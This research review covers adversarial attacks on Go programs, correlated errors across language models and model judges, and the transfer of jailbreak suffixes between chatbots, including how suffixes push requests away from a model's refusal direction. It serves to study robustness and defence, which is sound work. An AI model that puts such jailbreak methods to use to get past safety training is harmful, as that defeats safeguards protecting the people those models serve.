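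Tseng and colleagues trained the adversary against the transformer program for 409 GPU-days (days of computing on one standard graphics chip), compared with 563 for the transformer program itself. Training the original adversary had already taken 2,223 GPU-days. The 78 percent therefore measures how well the strategy transfers after extensive further training. Tseng and colleagues did not train another adversary against the transformer program from random weights, so the experiment does not show how much starting from the old adversary helped.

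A convolutional program was also trained from scratch for comparison, using the same self-play method. The adversary that had been further trained to beat the transformer program also beat this one at a high rate, without any training against it. So an adversary can sometimes transfer well between separately trained Go programs without being changed. This adversary had originally learned to beat KataGo, which is also convolutional, and that may have helped.

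The low rates for the unchanged adversary probably understate how much the programs have in common. The adversary looks ahead by predicting KataGo's moves, so its predictions are often wrong against Leela Zero. Wrong predictions can make it lose even after the trap has worked. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert among the researchers, reviewed ten games that the adversary had lost to KataGo itself. In four of them, the adversary could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn but let KataGo save the stones, sometimes because it had predicted KataGo's replies without allowing for KataGo's look-ahead. Such mistakes should be more common against a program whose network it has never played. The 6.1 percent win rate against Leela Zero therefore reflects both that program's flaw and how well the adversary predicts its moves, so a low win rate for an unchanged adversary is weak reassurance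 in an audit.

Pelrine's games support this reading. After studying the adversary's games, he carried out the attack without help from a computer. He set up a small group as bait, let the program surround it, enclosed the program's ring of stones, and kept enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. He won 14 of 15 games against the KataGo bot, then gave it head starts of three, five and nine stones and won each time.

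For comparison, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, played ordinary Go with a two-stone head start and beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026 (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). That head start was worth about 17 points, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Pelrine won after giving his opponent more than four times as many stones.

Pelrine's 93 percent win rate came from 14 wins against a customised KataGo, so it mainly shows that a person can learn the attack, not how often the attack transfers between independently trained programs. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero playing with 100,000 visits, which is better evidence of transfer. Other players beat ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai with the attack, and Tseng and colleagues report that Golaxy is vulnerable too. FineArt and Golaxy are closed-source, so the attack worked on programs that outsiders could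 not inspect. However, these wins were reported without a count of failed attempts, so they show only that the programs can fail in this way.

### Earlier versions of the same program

KataGo's developers publish copies of the network saved throughout training. The adversary trained against the final network also did well against a copy from about a quarter of the way through training, but not against a much earlier and smaller one. Attacks that beat the early copy did not transfer well to the later ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that different copies have their own vulnerabilities.

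An early network can also withstand the attack by accident. The adversary's win rate against the early copy started to fall partway through training, and Pelrine looked at games from that period. He suspected that this copy was no better at judging the danger but made many unnecessary defensive moves when far ahead, as human beginners do. Some of these moves happened to save the group under attack. A drop in the transfer rate can therefore come from a different style of play, even if both networks misjudge the same position.

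Longer training against one network can also make an adversary less effective against others, just as taking more small steps can fit an image perturbation too closely to the model it was made on. The adversary that relied on early passing eventually won nearly every game against the final network, but its win rate against a copy from a quarter of the way through that network's training fell to about 22 percent.

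### Repairs that stop only the known attack

From December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, started 0.08 percent of the program's practice games from positions with a cyclic attack under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won only 6 percent of its games against the new network without look-ahead, and none of 400 games when the network could look ahead. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary against the new network for another 1,155 GPU-days. It won 47 percent of 400 games against that network with 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings. The adversary's win rate against the original KataGo fell from 97 to 56 percent.

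Tseng and colleagues retrained an adversary, which then won 65 percent of its games against KataGo's December 2023 network with 4,096 visits. After Wu added positions from that attack to KataGo's training games, the same adversary won only 3 percent against the May 2024 network. But another retrained adversary, which built larger rings, beat the May 2024 network after 293 GPU-days of training.

Tseng and colleagues report that refitting raised the win rate from zero to 92 percent, but the win rate depends on how far KataGo looks ahead. The adversary with the larger rings won 75 percent of its games when the May 2024 network used 4,096 visits and 56 percent when it used 65,536. The repairs helped somewhat, since the win rates stayed below those against the original KataGo. In the first round of repairs, refitting also took more computation per percentage point gained than the original attack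 did.

The researchers also tried a more systematic defence. Over nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. In each round, KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95 percent of its games against the adversary it faced in training when using 256 visits. But the ninth round's adversary, trained against the final version of KataGo, won 59 percent of its games against that version at 4,096 visits and 42 percent at 65,536.

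They also tested the final version against an adversary trained from an early copy of the original adversary, saved before it learned to capture rings. The new adversary still found a cyclic attack, which won 81 percent of games when the program used 512 visits but only 4 percent when it used 4,096. Because the adversary started without knowing how to capture rings, this was close to a fresh search, and the result suggests that nine rounds of repairs had left much of the original flaw in place. In the comments on *Beyond the Board*, Wu likewise classes both this attack and the one on the transformer program as attacks on cyclic groups. The attacks differ in the size and position of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it. Tseng and colleagues consider these differences trivial for a person, who could defend against all the attacks in much the same way, but each new variation defeated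 a program that had learned to handle the previous ones.

Attacks sometimes transferred between the two kinds of repaired program. The last adversary from the nine rounds won 36 percent of its games against the December 2023 network with 4,096 visits, although it had never trained against that network. In the other direction, an adversary trained against the December 2023 network won only 5 percent of its games against the program from the nine rounds. Both programs are descendants of KataGo, so they were not trained independently.

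One adversary found a flaw unrelated to rings. It got the December 2023 network to give up two stones needlessly, in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions then stopped the network from taking a stone back. This "gift" attack won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but none against the original KataGo or the transformer program, even when they used only four visits. However, Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudged positions from these games, so the failed attacks don't show that the flaw was specific to the December 2023 network. The adversary had probably become so specialised that it could no longer steer other networks into positions they would misjudge.

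### Why separately trained programs misjudge rings

Wu suspects that the network passes information from stone to stone along a group and, when the group forms a ring, fails to detect that the information has returned to where it started. The network would then count the same liberties several times and greatly overestimate the group's safety. KataGo's convolutional design made this plausible, because small filters cover only one part of the board at a time.

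Tests of single positions support the idea that rings are the problem. Wang and colleagues took positions with a ring and broke it by recolouring or moving one or two stones, which barely changed the state of the game. Many versions of KataGo then judged the position very differently. Tseng and colleagues found the same kind of error in the transformer program on a small 11 by 11 board. In a position that black was winning, the program gave white an 80 percent chance of victory. Swapping one stone broke the ring, and the estimate fell to 2 percent. These tests do not depend on how well an adversary plays, so they are more direct evidence of a shared flaw than the win rates are.

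The transformer's errors rule out the convolutional design as the cause, though the design may still affect how easily the flaw develops. The comparison program, which was convolutional, became vulnerable to the original adversary at a lower playing strength than the transformer did. (In the comments on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, a reply reports that convolutional networks with larger filters did no better. But those networks learned from old KataGo games, so they may have inherited its misjudgements.)

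Tseng and colleagues regard self-play as a likely cause. A program that only plays opponents with its own strength and style rarely faces a ring built on purpose, so it can keep a faulty rule for judging groups without losing games because of it. A second weakness of the transformer program fits this explanation. A professional player beat it in one game with the Flying Dagger, a notoriously complicated opening. Early versions of KataGo also mishandled this opening, until its developers added positions from it to the practice games. Tseng and colleagues left such positions out, and the weakness reappeared. This is weaker evidence than the rings, however, because the opening is also hard for people.

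Lack of practice can't be the whole explanation, because the repaired programs met many rings during training and still failed when the details changed. This suggests that neural networks have a more general difficulty learning the right rule from examples. The experiments can't separate this difficulty from the effects of self-play, because every program tested was a neural network that learned mainly from games against itself. The transformer program also received the same description of the board as KataGo, including some features calculated by hand-written rules, and used the same output layers. A strong program trained without self-play, or against a varied population of opponents, would be a better test.

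KataGo has since adopted transformers. *Transformers Are Here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports stronger analysis with fewer misreadings of complicated fights. These improvements are not evidence that the new networks can handle rings, because in the experiments of Tseng and colleagues, both the transformer program and the convolutional one became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they grew stronger. In August 2026, the champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people could beat the best programs by deliberately playing nonsense, even after giving the programs nine handicap stones, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). He gave no games or program versions, so his remark doesn't show whether the transformer networks still have the flaw.

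## Ordinary mistakes compared across seeds and providers

The adversaries that beat KataGo and most of the perturbed pictures came from long searches. Models also make mistakes on inputs that nobody designed to fool them, such as exam questions and everyday photographs. The evidence on whether these mistakes carry over between models seems mixed. Copies of one model trained from different seeds can behave very differently on unfamiliar inputs, but models from different companies often give the same wrong answer to an exam question.

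### A hundred copies of one language model

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, an early transformer language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies all started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of a small final layer and the order of the training examples.

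On the standard test, whose questions resembled the training examples, every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. All 100 copies got the same 526 of the 9,815 questions wrong. If their errors were independent, there would almost certainly not be even one question that every copy got wrong.

A second test contained sentence pairs that defeat simple shortcuts, such as assuming that a sentence follows from any sentence containing the same words. The table gives the copies' accuracy on four types of pair. Guessing would score 50 percent.

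| Mistaken inference | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist, so the artist mentioned the senators | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors, so the doctors saw the manager | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| The senators were helped by the managers, so the senators helped the managers | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| The judges resigned or the athletes saw the author, so the athletes saw the author | 0% | 3% | 0% |

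The last two rows matter as much as the 0-to-66 range that people usually cite from this study. Every copy failed almost every time on those sentences, so the copies behaved alike even though the test was unfamiliar. Even on the swapped sentences, the average copy was wrong 81 percent of the time, so a swap that fooled one copy would usually fool another. The exceptions were a minority of copies that had learned some grammar.

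*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) discusses these exceptions. One group of copies used sentence structure with some success, while another treated a sentence as little more than a bag of words. The paper cites earlier research that found the two groups' weights in separate low-loss regions.

### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found similar variation in several fields. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many different models that do equally well on new data of the kind they were trained on.

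One of their examples is a simple model of an epidemic. Each infected person infects β others a day at first and stays infectious for D days on average. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so only this difference can be estimated from early case counts. The values β = 0.3 and D = 10 give a growth rate of 0.2, and so do β = 0.45 and D = 4. But at the peak, about 30 percent of the population have the disease in the first case and only about 12 percent in the second. Both versions fit the early data perfectly, and which one the fitting program returns depends on its starting point.

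D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with *structural* failures, in which relying on a misleading clue improves accuracy on the training data. Doctors often draw ink marks around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous, so a network trained on such photographs becomes more accurate by relying on the ink. Every network trained on those photographs should then learn to rely on it.

Researchers looked for underspecification by retraining models with new seeds and comparing how much their scores varied on a standard test with how much they varied on a harder or more specific one.

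| Task and number of runs | Standard test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, ResNet-50 (50) | 75.9% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Coarsely pixelated pictures: 19.7%, standard deviation 2.4 points |
| Photographs, BiT (30) | 86.2% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Low-contrast pictures: 46.2%, standard deviation 1.9 points |
| Sentence similarity, BERT (100) | Correlation with human ratings: 0.87–0.90 | Correlation of gender associations with the share of women in each job: 0.3–0.7 |
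| Working out whom a pronoun refers to, BERT (100) | 96.0–96.5% correct | The same gender correlation: 0.26–0.51 |

For the language tasks, they pretrained five BERT models from scratch and fine-tuned each one 20 times. The pretraining seed also affected the results, including those on the shortcut test that McCoy and colleagues had used. The 100 copies in McCoy's study therefore probably varied less than fully retrained models would.

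Ten copies of a model that reads retinal photographs varied more on a camera type absent from training than on the standard test. The evidence from a model that classifies skin conditions is weaker, because sampling noise could explain the variation within most skin types.

Noise also affects ordinary test scores. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs each for a smaller and a larger BERT model. The smaller model's scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but the estimated standard deviation on an unlimited supply of similar questions was 0.21, so most of the apparent difference between seeds was due to chance in which questions the test included. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of the difference was real.

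Models can also disagree often while sharing many failures. D'Amour and colleagues tested the retrained ResNet-50 networks on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs that show objects in varied positions and settings. Pairs of networks gave different labels to 51 percent of these photographs, compared with 25 percent of ordinary photographs from the same classes. Each network labeled only about 26 percent of ObjectNet correctly. Since two networks agreed on 49 percent, they must have given the same wrong label to at least 23 percent. With more than a hundred possible labels, independent mistakes would rarely coincide.

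### Agreement beyond chance

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. The usual correction is a number called κ (kappa):

κ = (observed − expected)/(1 − expected)

Here "observed" is the share of questions on which the models are both right or both wrong, and "expected" is what that share would be if their errors were independent. Two models that are each 90 percent accurate would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent of questions by chance. If they actually agree on 90 percent, κ = (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more often than they would by chance, and a κ of 1 means they err on exactly the same questions.

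These figures give a transfer rate, the share of one model's errors that the other also makes. Each model is wrong on 10 percent of questions. They disagree on 10 percent, so each is wrong alone on 5 percent and both are wrong on another 5 percent. The transfer rate is therefore one half, compared with one tenth if the errors were independent. For any two models with the same error rate e, the transfer rate is e + κ(1 − e).

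The maximum possible κ is lower when two models differ in accuracy. If one is 90 percent accurate and the other 70 percent, κ cannot exceed about 0.41, even if the weaker model also misses every question the better one misses. This form of κ also counts two different wrong answers to the same question as agreement.

In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) used κ, which they call *error consistency*, to compare 16 convolutional image networks with one another and with people. On pictures reduced to line drawings, the highest κ was 0.79, between a 121-layer network and an 18-layer network from different families. Networks from the same family agreed more on average, but agreement was high between almost all pairs of networks.

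People agreed with each other less than the networks did. On pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, κ averaged 0.33 between two people and 0.07 between a person and a ResNet-50. People and networks found different pictures hard, so general difficulty cannot explain why the networks agreed so well. But all the networks had learned from ImageNet, so the comparison does not separate the effect of shared data from that of similar design.

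McCoy and colleagues' BERT copies agreed about as closely on their standard test. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1 percent of the questions, which implies a κ of at least 0.74.

### Rival companies, same wrong answers

Another measure for multiple-choice questions is how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) calculated this rate from published answers on two leaderboards. On HELM, which covered 71 models and had four options per question, the rate was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent if models picked among the wrong options at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random picks.

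Sharing a developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2 on HELM. Sharing a base architecture added about 8 points on Hugging Face, but HELM lacked consistent data on architecture. Accuracy had a larger effect on HELM than on Hugging Face. The HELM regression predicts that two models from different developers will agree 74 percent of the time if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, and 52 percent if both are one standard deviation less accurate. On Hugging Face, two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed only about 5 points more than two average models.

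Two models on HELM, one from Google and one from the company Writer, chose the same wrong option on more than 99.8 percent of the questions both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models, but such close agreement makes an undisclosed link likely.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Their version of κ counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to each option. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy, and the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Models used as judges also gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after allowing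 for accuracy. Someone using one model to grade another may therefore miss errors the two share.

More recent models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two answers and checked the choices against reference labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91 to 93 percent of 400 pairs, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. Two of them erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. For models of equal accuracy, this correlation equals κ, so one judge would make about 60 percent of the errors another makes.

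Five smaller open models, which were right on 66 percent of pairs on average, had an error correlation of only 0.20 with one another and 0.07 with the leading models. Leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models, so choosing models from different companies does not ensure separate errors. Neither does changing the seed, since Hossain and colleagues measured correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between two copies of a smaller judge trained from different seeds.

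Models can choose the same wrong answers without all failing on the same questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time, but only 1.6 percent of the questions were missed by all 15 models.

Forecasting errors show the highest correlations, but these are harder to interpret. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for people in earlier research. If two forecasters both give a coin a 50 percent chance of landing heads, their errors will match perfectly however it lands, though neither has made a mistake. Part of the correlation therefore comes from events that no forecaster could have predicted. The human figures came from other questions, so comparing the models with people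 does not remove this effect.

### Hard questions and wrong answer keys

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, object that models may agree simply because some questions are harder than others. Suppose a fifth of the questions are hard, and two models each get 40 percent of the hard questions and 2.5 percent of the easy ones wrong. Each model is then 90 percent accurate overall. Even if their errors are independent within each group, both are wrong on about 3.3 percent of all questions, compared with 1 percent if their errors were independent across all questions, and κ is 0.25.

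When Jo and colleagues adjusted for each question's difficulty, estimated from the models' answers, the excess agreement on HELM shrank greatly and became slightly negative for some pairs. On Hugging Face, models still formed clusters that seemed to reflect their developer and model family.

The adjustment can also hide shared flaws. A question counts as difficult if most models get it wrong, so a misconception they all share is counted as difficulty. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with 40 random forests, which are simple prediction programs built from decision trees. The forests seemed to err independently when analysed alone, but adding other kinds of program to the comparison showed that the forests' errors were correlated. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty and ability can explain away any pattern of agreement.

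Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty by measuring it on the smaller open models. The correlation between leading models hardly changed, staying at 0.47 on the first set of pairs and falling from 0.42 to 0.38 on a second. This is evidence against the simplest version of the objection that difficulty explains the correlation. However, the leading and smaller models shared few errors, so the smaller ones may be a poor measure of what is hard for the leading ones.

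Wrong labels are a more serious problem when models are accurate. Suppose two judges each make independent errors on 5 percent of pairs, and 3 percent of the reference labels are wrong. Whenever both judges are right about a mislabelled pair, the test counts a shared error. Their measured accuracy is about 92 percent and their error correlation is 0.33, even though their real errors are independent. McCoy and colleagues noticed that some of the 526 questions that every BERT copy got wrong seemed to have wrong labels. As models improve, wrong labels cause a larger share of their measured errors, which could partly explain why agreement between models rises with accuracy.

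When Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10 percent of the labels at random, the correlation rose only from 0.21 to 0.23. But they tested this on the smaller judges, which make so many errors that bad labels have relatively little effect. Checking by hand the pairs that all three leading models got wrong would be more informative.

On multiple-choice tests, models may also choose the same wrong answer because some wrong options are more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* adjusts for this by using other models to estimate how often wrong answers to each question coincide. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, the remaining κ averaged 0.17 for the pairs whose writing was most similar in structure and 0.09 for the least similar pairs. These values are smaller but still above chance, and the method does not fully remove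 the effect of question difficulty.

A model may also favour a particular answer letter. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, compared 24 models and found that the largest pattern in their errors, apart from overall skill, followed the letter when the options were reordered. One small model, Llama-3.2-1B, caused most of this pattern.

### What the training data settle and what they leave open

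The findings on seeds and on companies are compatible because the studies mostly used different kinds of input. McCoy and colleagues found that BERT models differed most on sentences unlike the training examples. Kim and colleagues used standard exam questions, on which the BERT result would also suggest many shared errors.

A plausible interpretation is that mistakes recur across models when the training data favour them, and vary with the seed when the data don't determine the right behaviour. If most texts on a subject repeat the same misconception, every company's model is likely to learn it, but if the examples never show whether word order matters, models from different training runs may treat it differently. The distinction between structural failures and underspecification would then apply not only to copies of one model but also to models from different companies, whose training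 data probably overlap.

The interpretation is still untested, and it could easily become circular. All 100 BERT copies failed on passive sentences but differed on swapped ones. The only evidence that the training data determined how the copies handled passive sentences, but not swapped ones, is this result itself. A fair test would require predicting from the training data alone which mistakes will recur.

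One such test would add training examples that settle an open question, such as swapped sentences with correct labels, and then retrain with many seeds. The differences between copies on new swapped sentences should largely disappear. Adding consistently mislabelled swaps should instead make nearly all the copies fail. If the copies still varied widely in both cases, the interpretation would be wrong or at least incomplete.

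Another test would be to train models on two collections of text that do not overlap and contain different misconceptions, using several seeds and two architectures for each. If the data determine which mistakes recur, models trained on the same text should share more errors than models with the same architecture trained on different text. Both groups would need similar accuracy and a hand-checked answer key, because differences in accuracy or mistakes in the key could change κ. If models trained on different texts shared just as many errors, those errors would more likely come from the questions or from how neural networks learn.

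## Laboratory tests of jailbreak transfer between language models

A 2023 experiment suggested that a jailbreak found on one company's model can work on another's, and researchers have disagreed about the result ever since. Models from rival companies may share ordinary mistakes because they learn from much the same text. But each developer teaches refusal separately, with its own examples and rules, so one might expect jailbreaks not to transfer.

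### Suffixes that carried over to ChatGPT

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) attacked chatbots with a *suffix*, a short, mostly meaningless string of text added to the end of a harmful request. A search with white-box access to a model adjusts the string piece by piece until the model is likely to begin its answer by agreeing. They ran the search on two sizes of Vicuna, an open model, and once on Vicuna together with Guanaco, another open model. They then added the suffixes to 388 new harmful requests and sent them to commercial models. The table shows how often each model complied.

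| What the researchers sent | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With the better of two suffixes from Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| With one suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| With up to four suffixes in turn | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

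The last row overstates how well any single suffix transfers, because a request counts as answered if any of the four worked. PaLM 2 also got several tries at each request, while the GPT and Claude models got one. Still, most of the rates are far above those for the request alone, and the suffixes were developed on models built by other organisations.

Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, so the source model had partly learned to imitate GPT-3.5, which was therefore not a fully independent target. Zou and colleagues suggest this is one reason their attack worked so much better on GPT-3.5 than on Claude 2, but it does not easily explain the results for PaLM 2 and Claude 1. They also found that a shorter search sometimes produced suffixes that transferred better, just as image perturbations transfer less well when they are computed in many small steps and fit their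 source network too closely.

### Thirteen open models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) challenged this result in a paper first titled *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. The final version, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), describes transfer as poor and inconsistent. The researchers repeated the search on Vicuna and Guanaco and tried the suffixes on 13 open models.

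Six of the 13 had gone through *preference training*, which makes a model more likely to give the kind of answer that raters prefer. These were two models each from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families. On all six, the suffixes caused almost no increase, on average, in the rate of harmful answers. The other seven had learned to refuse, if at all, by copying example answers, and the suffixes worked on some of them, including MPT-7B and Koala-7B.

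The two experiments differed in several ways:

| | 2023 experiment | 2024 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Target models | Open and commercial models | 13 open models, six with preference training |
| Requests | 388 not used in the search | 25 used in the search |
| What counted as success | No stock refusal phrase in the answer | A classifier, Llama Guard, labelled the answer harmful |
| Figure reported | Best of several suffixes | Average of three suffixes, minus the rate for the request alone |
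| Length of search | 500 steps | Up to 24 hours, about 1,730 steps on average |

To find out which difference mattered, Meade and colleagues reran part of the 2023 experiment with its own scoring rule, number of steps and type of request. Their results for Vicuna, Guanaco and MPT were similar to the original ones. The suffixes did not transfer to the smaller Llama 2 model, for which the original paper gave no transfer result. They conclude that the results disagree because they tested a wider range of models. This is convincing for Llama 2, but the rerun did not include the four Gemma and Starling models, so the longer search may have contributed to the poor transfer to them. In the later experiment, the suffixes also transferred to GPT-3.5, but hardly to GPT-4.

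It is less clear that the preference-trained models have different weaknesses from the rest. The search often failed even when the researchers ran it directly on these models. Suffixes computed on the larger Llama 2 model raised that model's own rate of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average. A suffix that barely works on its source model is a poor test of transfer from it, and a model that resists a direct search will also resist suffixes computed on other models. The near-zero rates therefore show mainly that this kind of search is weak against preference-trained models.

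The results also don't establish that preference training protects the resistant models. In one controlled comparison, Meade and colleagues trained the same 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same data, once by preference training and once by copying answers. Both versions were about equally easy to break. The researchers suspect that the model was too small or had too little data. But some of the resistant models had also been tested extensively by people trying to break them, which may matter as much as the training method.

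*Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* supports the 2023 result and reports that suffixes transfer even when the search uses a single model and a single request. Part of the dispute is probably over whether to measure the best suffix or the average one. The best suffix matters for judging risk, because an attacker can keep it and discard the rest, but the average is a better guide to whether one model's failures predict another's.

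### Newer commercial models

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) also tested transfer from open to commercial models. The researchers optimised suffixes on the small model Qwen3-4B to make prompt injections more effective. The suffixes worked roughly a quarter to a third of the time on other Qwen models, but less than 2 percent of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7 percent on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

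Other kinds of attack succeeded more often. *JailBound* (2026) reports that jailbreaks optimised on Qwen2.5-14B succeeded on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 21 percent of cases, compared with under 2 percent for the suffixes. The two experiments used different tasks and scoring, and some of the 21 percent may be due to the prompts the search started with. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that Claude's resistance to one form of attack is a poor predictor of its resistance to another.

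In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), researchers took 40 staged conversations that had received the highest harm score on gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and replayed them word for word on other models. Seven succeeded on Claude Opus 4.7 and six on Claude Sonnet 4.6. With a sample of 40, the true rate for Opus could be from about 9 to 32 percent. The conversations worked much more often on two GPT models and on Gemini 3 Flash. Sharing a developer with gpt-oss-120B might explain the GPT results, but not the Gemini result.

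Claude's lower rates may not reflect different weaknesses in the model itself. *JailBound* lists filters around the deployed system, the model's size and its safety training as possible causes, and a tester with only black-box access cannot separate their effects. Meade and colleagues drew few conclusions from commercial models for this reason.

A general jailbreak strategy can transfer between models even when its exact wording might not. *Structural Jailbreaks Generalize but Do Not Compound* (2026) tested a type of jailbreak that others had reported on OpenAI's models on two Google models, using about 30 harmful requests for each. Gemini 2.5 Flash complied 90 percent of the time and its smaller version 80 percent, compared with 0 and 3 percent when the requests were made plainly. These rates measure the transfer of a strategy, so they are not comparable with the rates for replayed suffixes.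 All of the commercial models tested in these experiments are older than the strongest models of late 2026.

### Models that represent text alike

The results so far do little to explain why a jailbreak works on one new model and not on another. Angell and colleagues studied this question in 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 known jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts, and drew ten answers to each prompt from each model. A language model then scored the roughly two million answers from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful they were.

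The researchers used a prompt's strength on the source model (its average score) to predict its success on the target (the best of its ten scores). A prompt that scores 1 once and 0 nine times has the highest possible success but a strength of only 0.1.

They also needed a way to compare the insides of models whose internal numbers have no common meaning. They gave every model the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded the representation at a point four fifths of the way through the network. For each prompt, they then listed the 100 others whose representations lay closest to it. The similarity of two models is the overlap between their lists:

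similarity = neighbours on both lists / neighbours on at least one list

If two models share 60 of 100 neighbours for each prompt, their lists contain 140 different prompts, and the similarity is 60/140, or 0.43. Unrelated lists would give about 0.005. Rotating a model's whole representation leaves the neighbours unchanged, so two models that store the same information in differently oriented spaces can still score as similar.

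Angell and colleagues measured transfer by how well a prompt's strength on the source model predicts whether it succeeds on the target. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeds on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that fails. A value of 0.5 means that strength on the source provides no information about success on the target, and 1 means that it separates the two groups perfectly.

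Among the 380 ordered pairs of models, no highly similar pair had weak transfer, so high similarity seems to be a good warning sign. Some dissimilar pairs also had strong transfer, so low similarity does not rule it out. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six models are that large, and three of them are versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters.

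The strong transfer between dissimilar models may come partly from the prompts, because some strategies work on almost any model and others on almost none. The prompts would then rank in much the same order on two models with no special weakness in common, and AUROC would be high. The researchers also averaged the two directions of each pair, which hides any case where jailbreaks carry over from model A to model B but not from B to A.

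Angell and colleagues found that training one model on another's harmless answers increased both the similarity between the models and the transfer of jailbreaks, which suggests that similarity is a cause of transfer. Meade and colleagues trained a model on the answers of the smaller Llama 2 model, and it learned to refuse ordinary harmful requests nearly as reliably as the original. But a suffix search broke the imitator within 100 steps, by which point it had had no success against the original. A tester who builds a surrogate this way may therefore find many failures that the target does not have.

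*AnchorRep* (2026) describes the opposite intervention, a defence that pushes a model's representations away from a pattern that attacks share. On Mistral-7B, attack suffixes used on requests they were not made for succeeded 51 percent of the time without the defence and 2 percent with it. These figures measure transfer between requests on a single model, so they support the idea only indirectly.

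### How a suffix suppresses refusal

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked more closely at what a successful suffix does inside a model. They used four open models: Qwen 2.5 (3 billion parameters), Llama 3.2 (1 billion), Vicuna (13 billion) and Llama 2 (7 billion). For each of 100 harmful requests, they ran the suffix search with 100 random seeds, which produced 10,000 suffixes per model. They then tried each suffix on the other 99 requests.

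Their explanation relies on the *refusal direction*, which Arditi and colleagues had described in 2024. To find it, one averages a model's internal numbers over many harmful prompts and subtracts the average over harmless ones. Adding the result to the internal numbers makes the model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model more willing to answer harmful ones. If v is this direction, a the representation of a request, and a′ the representation of the same request with a suffix, then:

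push = a · v − a′ · v

A large push means the suffix moved the request well away from refusal. Ball and colleagues tested how well this and other features predict whether a suffix works on a new request. When they considered push alone, an increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by between 3.6 and 35, depending on the model. When they combined the features, push remained the strongest predictor in every model except Vicuna, where the request's tendency towards refusal before the suffix was added mattered more. Similarity in meaning between the old request and the new one hardly helped predict success.

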